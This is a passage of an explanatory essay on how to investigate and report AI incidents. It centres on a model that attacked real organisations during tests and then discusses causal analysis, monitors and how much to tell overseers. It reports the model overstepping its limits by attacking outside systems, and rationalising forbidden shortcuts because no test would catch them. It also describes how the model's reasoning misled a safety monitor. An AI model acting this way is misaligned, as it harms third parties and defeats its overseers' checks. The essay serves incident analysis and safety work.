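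Anthropic was also investigating its own product. It signed an agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation with wide access to transcripts and staff. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks from September and could be extended. METR doesn't appear to have published findings from the investigation by early December 2026. Two other METR publications are easy to mistake for those findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on that risk report, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) concerns an attack by OpenAI's agents.

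The best independent evidence comes from UK AISI, which had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI staff had enabled internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection can't explain those runs.

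*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

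*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action alone doesn't prove misalignment, and that closer study of alarming behaviour has mostly found benign explanations. The shutdown experiments are an example, at least as Google DeepMind interprets them. Mythos 5 is an exception, because closer study made the initial benign explanation less plausible.

### Preventing the harm and explaining the behaviour

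Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. The September experiments don't contradict this, since a model can't break into a company it can't reach. But that doesn't mean the open connection explains why the models behaved as they did.

In simplified form, the harm required that the model could reach outside systems and that it was willing to attack them. These two conditions form a minimal sufficient set, so removing either one prevents the harm. Each is an INUS condition in Mackie's sense. Isolating the model would have worked, which shows that access to outside systems was necessary here but doesn't explain why the model was willing to attack them.

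As with the deleted file, the explanation depends on whether the failure test counts successes or attempts. Isolation prevents successful break-ins but doesn't remove the model's tendency to attempt them, which matters wherever a model needs internet access to do its job. Anthropic thinks such attacks are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to hack anything and its usual safeguards are on.

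AISI (2026) separates the two questions in its account of its own incident. It argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, and it investigates alignment failures separately. Some press coverage was less careful. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported on the September assessment but still presented the misconfiguration as the cause.

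### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic then asked why Mythos 5 reasoned as it did and found no single root cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning, such as deciding that a forbidden shortcut was acceptable because no test would detect it, appeared in roughly 2% to 3% of the model's training episodes. They didn't become more common as training went on, so training wasn't obviously rewarding them.

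Anthropic's decision to remove some early training tasks from Mythos 5 probably contributed. The tasks were designed to teach limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting that it was impossible. Anthropic trained one version with these tasks and one without. It had weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range the company had seen between training runs, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the tasks a mistake.

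To test the effect of such tasks, researchers returned to a point midway through training, where the model averaged about 5.2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning. The released model scored 4.1, while a version trained from that midway point with a broader set of alignment tasks scored 2.8. This supports the general explanation, but it doesn't show what the few discarded tasks would have done, because the new set was larger.

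Newer models also behave better in simulations of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The reason may be improved training or greater awareness of being tested. If it is awareness, the improvement may not carry over to real systems.

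### Cut sets and common causes

Safety engineers have dealt with combinations of causes since the early 1960s, when they developed fault trees to study missile launch systems. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works down through "and" and "or" gates to basic events, such as a failed valve. A minimal cut set is a subset-minimal sufficient set of basic events.

Suppose an agent under test harms an outside organisation if it can reach the internet, attacks something there and gets past a monitor. Staff leave the connection open by mistake in 1% of runs and open it on purpose in 2%. The agent attacks in 20% of the runs where it can reach the internet, and the monitor misses 10% of attacks.

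| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability per run |
|---|---|---|
| Connection open by mistake, attack, monitor misses it | 1% × 20% × 10% | 0.02% |
| Connection open on purpose, attack, monitor misses it | 2% × 20% × 10% | 0.04% |

In total, about six runs in 10,000 are harmful. Eliminating mistaken connections leaves four, while halving the agent's tendency to attack leaves three. The hitting-set rule gives three minimal preventing sets: stopping the agent from ever attacking, ensuring the monitor never misses an attack, or closing both kinds of connection.

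The multiplication assumes that the events are independent. If a common cause produces several of them at once, the true risk can be much higher. Suppose the monitor reads the agent's reasoning, and the argument that persuades the agent it is in a simulation always persuades the monitor too. The monitor then misses every attack, and the risk rises from six to 60 runs in 10,000. Listing the cut sets wouldn't reveal the problem, because they stay the same.

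Something similar happened when Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript. The model's reasoning during the attack also made the attack harder to detect, since the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the reasoning and about half when it couldn't.

Adding a second monitor helps less than it seems if both share a weakness. Two independent monitors that each miss 10% of attacks would both miss only 1%. Engineers often allow for shared causes with a "beta factor", the fraction of failures that affect all copies at once. With a beta factor of 20%, both monitors miss 2% of attacks for a shared reason and another 0.64% (8% × 8%) for separate reasons, or about 2.6% in total. A monitor that reads only the actions may be a better addition than a second one that reads the reasoning.

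### Whether there is a root cause

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, criticises the search for a single root cause in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that any chain of events extends further back than the investigation, so where investigators stop is partly arbitrary. They may stop at an event that is familiar, easy to fix or convenient to blame.

One of Leveson's examples is the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. One account blamed a worker who had washed out some pipes without inserting a disc to keep water from reaching a tank of toxic chemicals. But the tank's refrigeration was also off, and the tower meant to burn escaping gas was out of service. Leveson sees these failures as results of a long decline in safety at the plant, and the worker's mistake as almost incidental. If the failures are treated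 as independent, they look like an extraordinary coincidence. She recommends asking why the controls that should have kept the whole system safe, including those that depend on managers and regulators, were inadequate.

Commentators on the 2026 incidents also ended their explanations at different points. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, notes that AISI had enabled internet access deliberately, Anthropic's tests had it by accident, and OpenAI's agents had found their own way out. Martin says "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". This explanation covers more incidents than the misconfiguration does, but it doesn't explain why the models attacked anyone.

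The reply to Leveson is that investigators have to stop somewhere. Every cause has earlier causes, and a report that traces every accident to management culture may give an engineer nothing to repair. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen observed in 1990 that investigators tend to stop at a familiar cause they know how to fix. Stopping there can be a bias, but it can also be sensible if the fix works.

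Both sides have a point. A reasonable rule is to keep investigating as long as the next answer could change what someone does and the evidence can support it. For Mythos 5, that means looking well beyond the open connection.

| Question | Answer | Possible response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why could it reach real systems? | A misconfiguration | Check isolation before every test | Direct inspection |
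| Why did it look outside the exercise? | The prompt set no limits, and there may have been no solution inside | State the limits as instructions and check that the task is solvable | Reruns with a scope reminder |
| Why did it continue despite the signs? | Biased reasoning and recklessness | Change the training and use monitors that the model's reasoning can't mislead | Several imperfect experiments that mostly agree |
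| Why did it reason that way? | No single cause, but missing training tasks probably contributed | Train on more tasks that reward stopping | One comparison of training runs |
| Why did Anthropic release that version? | It was more usable and seemed only slightly worse aligned | Give alignment results more weight in release decisions | The company's own account |

Further down the table, the evidence generally gets weaker but the responses apply to more situations. Checking isolation protects one kind of test, while better training could also help when a model is meant to have internet access. The last question is the kind Leveson wants investigators to ask, and they wouldn't get to it by investigating only the model.

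### What incident reporting rules ask

Official rules mostly let the company decide when an explanation goes far enough. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident once they establish that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before telling the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects the evidence, since an investigator can't rerun a model that its developer has already retrained.

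The article addresses whether the system caused the harm, but gives little guidance on how far to pursue the reasons. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* compares several frameworks and finds the same gap in Article 73's draft guidance and in the OECD's common reporting framework. The OECD framework has 29 reporting criteria, but doesn't explain how to establish the facts they cover.

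The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models goes further by calling for a root cause analysis, which covers the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, a company must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, but need not give the cause.

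METR wants companies to investigate their most serious incidents in more depth. According to The Decoder, METR proposes asking which "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them, ideally with independent researchers doing the work or reviewing it closely.

Short deadlines encourage short explanations. Anthropic published its July account six days after identifying the incidents and its reassessment 47 days after. A report due within 15 days would have contained the explanation that the company later withdrew. Article 73 lets a provider submit an incomplete report first and a complete one later, so regulators can get early notice without treating the first explanation as final. The second report needs to state which of the first report's claims about causes still hold, and what evidence led the provider to revise the others.

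## Choosing how much to tell the people who oversee the system

Investigators who know why a system failed still have to decide how much to tell the person who will act on their findings. A short explanation takes less time to read but may leave out a second cause. Most experiments on explanation length have measured which explanations people like, but people don't always like the ones that help them most. In the planning study described earlier, the explanations that people found more helpful didn't lead to significantly better plans.

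### Which explanations people like

The best-known evidence that people like short explanations comes from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo. In her 2007 experiments, described in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020), people had to explain why an alien had two symptoms. Either one disease had caused both, or two diseases had caused one each. People consistently preferred the single disease and switched only when the pair was at least ten times more probable, so they sometimes chose the less likely explanation because it had fewer causes.

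In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) found a similar preference in a study of meeting schedules. They recruited 130 people online and analysed the answers of 127. Each participant read two explanations of why a program had chosen one schedule over another. The shorter one cited two people's preferences and the longer one three or four.

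| Comparison | Found the shorter one easier to understand | Would give the shorter one to others |
|---|---|---|
| Two reasons or three | 64% | 64% |
| Two reasons or four | 81% | 78% |

Rachmut and colleagues had also predicted that people would understand shorter explanations better, but they asked only which one seemed easier. Extra reasons may matter less for a schedule than for a failure. Their program can stop listing reasons once it has shown that the other schedule is worse, because more reasons wouldn't change the conclusion, whereas a second cause of a failure can change which repair will work.

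How strongly people prefer explanations with fewer causes depends on how the causes combine. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment with 544 adults. The preference was strongest when there were two separate effects to explain, as in the alien's case. It was only modest when people chose between one cause that was enough to produce a single effect and two causes that were enough together. The deleted file is like this, since the stale note was enough alone and the order and permission were enough together. In a third causal structure, people preferred the more complex explanation.

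People also tend to prefer longer explanations of everyday events. In 2017, Zemla and colleagues had 235 people each rate one of 24 answers from a Reddit forum, on topics such as history and public health. Answers that cited more causes received higher ratings. Longer answers did too, but length stopped predicting the ratings once the researchers controlled for how well written the raters thought the answers were. In five later experiments, Zemla and colleagues (2023) found that people had a weaker preference for fewer causes when an explanation described how each cause produced its effect.

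Lim and Oppenheimer suggest that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. They wrote short scenarios, such as a university having a great year, with either one supporting detail or three.

| Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 286 | Predict how complex a satisfying explanation would be, from 1 to 9 | 5.59 for complex events, 4.95 for simple ones |
| 201 | Write an explanation | 31 words for complex events, 26 for simple ones, with about 1.3 causes in both |
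| 523 | Rate explanations from the second study | Each extra point of complexity raised satisfaction by 0.52 for complex events and 0.24 for simple ones |
| 253 | Same as the first, but with two details that either agreed or conflicted | 5.67 when they conflicted, 5.15 when they agreed |

In the third study, people were more satisfied with complex explanations even of simple events, so satisfaction can't depend only on matching an explanation's complexity to the event's. The explanations differed mainly in how fully they described a cause, not in how many causes they listed. The study therefore supports describing a cause in more depth, but is weak evidence for adding more causes.

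*Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* offers a reason for the mixed results. It argues that people take simplicity as a sign that an explanation was likely to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence. Their preference for simplicity was weaker when causes produced their effects only some of the time. Statistics may also weaken this preference. In experiments with 2,820 people, it often shrank or reversed once participants knew how reliable the causes were, according to Neuroscience News' *Why We’re Wired to Love Simple Solutions*. AI agents often fail in only some runs, and incident reports often give failure rates, so readers of these reports may tolerate more detail than the study participants who diagnosed aliens.

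*Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations in a setting closer to an overseer's work. It used a program that explains the conclusions of a system for detecting events such as illegal fishing. The program can leave out trivial logical steps, background knowledge, or the rules that connect the facts to the conclusion. When 111 lay participants and five people with a defence background compared explanations, they generally rated the more detailed version higher. But the lay participants did not rate the fullest version significantly higher than the one without the trivial steps.

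Most participants found the connecting rules helpful, but some objected to obvious statements, such as that 35°C is hotter than 25°C. One defence expert appreciated learning that the system's definition of "illegal fishing activities" doesn't require any fish. Blom and colleagues acknowledge that they measured people's preferences and did not test whether the explanations helped anyone make a decision.

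### Which explanations help people do better

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested how well people could use explanations of different sizes. They recruited 900 people for six experiments with fictional rules for matching meals or medicines to aliens. Participants had to predict the system's recommendation, check a recommendation, or decide whether changing one fact would alter it.

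Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took, and each new concept added about six. People also liked the longer explanations less. Neither extra lines nor new concepts significantly affected accuracy, but Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty would mainly have slowed them down. They also analysed only the 367 people who did well enough on the practice questions and didn't take too long over any question, so longer rules might cause more mistakes among other readers.

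The type of question affected accuracy more than the size of the explanation did. People made more mistakes when deciding whether a change would make a difference than when predicting a recommendation. Overseers face the harder question whenever they choose a repair.

People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules gave a recurring combination of conditions its own name than when they repeated the combination in full. A report that coins a term to save space may therefore take longer to understand. It is less certain whether extra lines or new concepts slow people more. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) describes earlier experiments by the same group in which extra lines slowed people more than new concepts did. Accuracy again changed little.

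An overseer also has to notice when a system is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied this in four experiments with 3,800 lay participants, who estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features of each flat. Some participants could see the weight it gave each feature, while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same in every version.

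People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, although following them would have improved their estimates. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced a flat with three bathrooms and only one bedroom much too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

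Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra figures had distracted people from the flat's odd layout. When they added a note pointing out unusual layouts, the difference almost disappeared. People who could see the weights also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where they estimated every price before seeing the model. This suggests that writers of incident reports should point out early what was unusual about the case, and that reviewers should write down their own view before reading the explanation.

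These studies don't support one ideal length for an explanation. An explanation can be too short for people to use, since people recognised only about a fifth of images from the pixels that were enough for a network. None of these studies tested people responsible for the safety of AI systems. The closest were the five defence experts, who only gave ratings and comments. A better test would give overseers reports of different lengths on a failure with known causes, and count how often they chose a repair that worked.

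### Scoring an explanation by the decision it leads to

The communication-first account of Harding and colleagues measures an explanation's effect on the listener's decision with a formula:

Goodness(m, w) = Σₐ π(a | m) · R(a, w) − Σₐ π₀(a) · R(a, w)

Here m is the explanation, w is what really happened, and R(a, w) is the listener's payoff from action a. The listener chooses action a with probability π(a | m) after hearing the explanation, and with probability π₀(a) without it. The score is the expected payoff with the explanation minus the expected payoff without it. It is zero if the explanation doesn't change the expected payoff, and negative if the explanation lowers it. The speaker's and listener's effort counts against the explanation separately.

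In the shared-milk example, Charlie and Dana both drank Bob's milk, and Bob has to decide whom to confront. Confronting one roommate has a utility of 1 if that person acted alone, 0 if both did it and −1 if that person is innocent. Confronting both has a utility of 1 if both did it and 0 otherwise. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 60% chance that Dana acted alone, a 30% chance that both did it and a 10% chance that Charlie acted alone.

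| What Bob hears | What he does | Payoff | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Confronts Dana | 0 | – |
| "Dana took it" | Confronts Dana | 0 | 0 |
| "Charlie took it" | Confronts both | 1 | 1 |
| "They both took it" | Confronts both | 1 | 1 |

The longest answer is better than "Dana took it", and worth giving if the extra effort lowers the score by less than one point. But it is no better than "Charlie took it", because Bob already suspects Dana and can work out the rest. If Bob had thought all three possibilities equally likely, he would have confronted both roommates anyway, so even the longest answer would have scored zero.

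### An overseer with three options

Suppose an agent keeps deleting company records. A wrong setting makes it purge certain folders, and the model also tends to treat vague orders as permission to delete. Either problem alone would keep the deletions going. The overseer can fix the setting, retrain the model or do both.

Before reading any explanation, the overseer thinks there is a 60% chance that only the setting is at fault, a 35% chance that only the model is, and a 5% chance that both are. Stopping the deletions is worth 10 points, while fixing the setting subtracts 2 and retraining subtracts 5.

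| Action | Only the setting is at fault | Only the model is at fault | Both are at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the setting | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| Retrain the model | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| Do both | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without an explanation, the overseer expects 4 points from fixing the setting (0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 2), −1.5 from retraining and 3 from doing both. The overseer therefore fixes the setting, but the deletions continue and the real payoff is −2.

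If investigators report only that the setting was enough to cause the deletions, the overseer makes the same choice, so the explanation scores 0. If they report only that the model's tendency was enough, the overseer raises the estimated chance that the model alone is at fault to 87.5%. Retraining then looks best, with an expected payoff of 3.75 points, but it leaves the setting wrong, so the real payoff is −5. This explanation is true and can't be any shorter, yet it scores −3. If the investigators report both causes, the overseer makes both repairs and gets 3 points, so that explanation scores 5.

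The scores change if someone has already made part of the decision, even when the costs and the overseer's initial beliefs stay the same. In one case, an engineer has fixed the setting as a precaution and the overseer only has to decide whether to retrain. In another, the company has agreed to retrain and the overseer only has to decide whether to fix the setting.

| Explanation | All three options open | Only retraining left to decide | Only the setting left to decide |
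|---|---|---|---|
| The setting was enough | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The model's tendency was enough | −3 | 5 | −8 |
| Each was enough by itself | 5 | 5 | 0 |

When the only remaining decision is whether to retrain the model, an overseer given no explanation would not retrain it, because it seems only 40% likely to be at fault. Learning about the model's tendency would lead the overseer to retrain it, and mentioning the setting as well adds nothing. When the only remaining decision is whether to fix the setting, the overseer would fix it even without an explanation, for a payoff of 8. Hearing only about the model would stop the overseer from fixing the setting and lose all 8 points.

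The two one-cause explanations are both smallest sufficient sets, so size is no reason to prefer one over the other. The two-cause explanation is the best or joint best in every column, so it is the safest choice when investigators don't know what the overseer has to decide. But finding the second cause may not be worth the effort if it takes hundreds of extra runs and wouldn't change the decision.

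These scores depend on what the overseer believed at the start. With initial chances of 45% for the setting alone, 25% for the model alone and 30% for both, the overseer would have made both repairs without any explanation. The account also assumes that the speaker knows what happened and wants only to help. Investigators are often unsure, and a company explaining its own failure may have other motives.

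### What readers infer from an omission

Harding and colleagues also allow for what listeners infer from what an explanation leaves out. In one of their examples, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before. He asks Alice why Charlie is cross, and she says "because you were late". Bob already knew that his lateness was one reason, but the answer is still useful. If Charlie were also cross about the birthday, Alice would have mentioned it, so Bob can leave it out of his apology.

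Bob's inference is reasonable because Alice chose her answer to help him, which a reduction program doesn't do. In the deleted-file example, the result depended on which fact the program tried to remove first. An overseer who treats such a result like Alice's answer will wrongly conclude that there was no other cause.

### When the reader's decision is unknown

A report may go to a regulator, a customer and an engineer, who each have a different decision to make. For such cases, Harding and colleagues propose a general-purpose test called the manipulation game. The listener picks one fact to change and scores a point for every possible situation where changing it would change the outcome. A useful explanation helps the listener pick a fact that scores well.

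Suppose an agent has write permission in 90% of runs and independently receives a vague clean-up order in 10%. It deletes a file only when it has both. Changing the order affects the outcome in the 90% of runs where the agent has permission, while changing the permission affects it only in the 10% with a vague order. The report should therefore name the order, the rarer cause. If either cause were enough by itself, the same reasoning would favour the more common one. Harding and colleagues note that people in experiments tend to choose causes the same way.

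However, starting a deletion scores as much in the game as preventing one, and an overseer normally cares only about prevention. For prevention, the order and the permission are equally good targets when the deletion needs both, because removing either one stops every deletion. If either cause is enough, the more common one is still the better target, because removing it leaves deletions in 10% of runs, while removing the rarer one leaves them in 90%.

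### What to put in the report

A reader can't tell from an explanation alone how the investigators tested it or what else they found. The table lists five things a report should include, with an example for the deleted file.

| What to state | Example | What a reader might otherwise assume |
|---|---|---|
| The failure test | The file is missing when the run ends, according to a program | The explanation covers every attempt to delete the file |
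| The kind of minimality | The stale note is the smallest sufficient set, from a check of all 16 sets | Any "minimal" result is the smallest |
| The range of alternatives | Every combination of the four facts, with the same model and folder | The result holds for other models and folders |
| The other minimal explanations | One, the clean-up order with write permission, from a complete search | There was no other cause |
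| Whether the fix worked on the original case | With the note cleared and the permission withdrawn, the file survived 30 runs, so the failure rate is probably below 10% | A fix that works on the shortened case will also work on the original |

Readers also need to know whether the explanation is a sufficient set or a preventing set and, if it is a sufficient set, whether anyone checked that every part is needed. Canizales and colleagues call a sufficient set a "weak" explanation if it may still contain unnecessary parts.

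For a preventing set, the report should give the new values as well as the facts to change. In Amgoud and Cooper's example about choosing an outing, the classifier picks the cinema when it is freezing and the friend likes reading. It would pick the mountain if the friend liked skiing instead, but still the cinema if the friend liked climbing. Saying "the friend's hobby made the difference" is therefore too vague. Similarly, an engineer who reads "we changed the clean-up order" can't tell which new wording saved the file.

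Amgoud and Cooper distinguish between changes to a set of facts that alter the decision whatever the new values are and changes that do so only with particular new values. They show that nearly all existing methods produce the second kind. They also prove that no method can always find the first kind, because some cases, including the cinema case, have none. A report should therefore distinguish "no guaranteed change exists", which can be a correct finding, from "we didn't find one".

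If nobody has tried the fix on the original case, the report should say so, because the failure may have a second cause.
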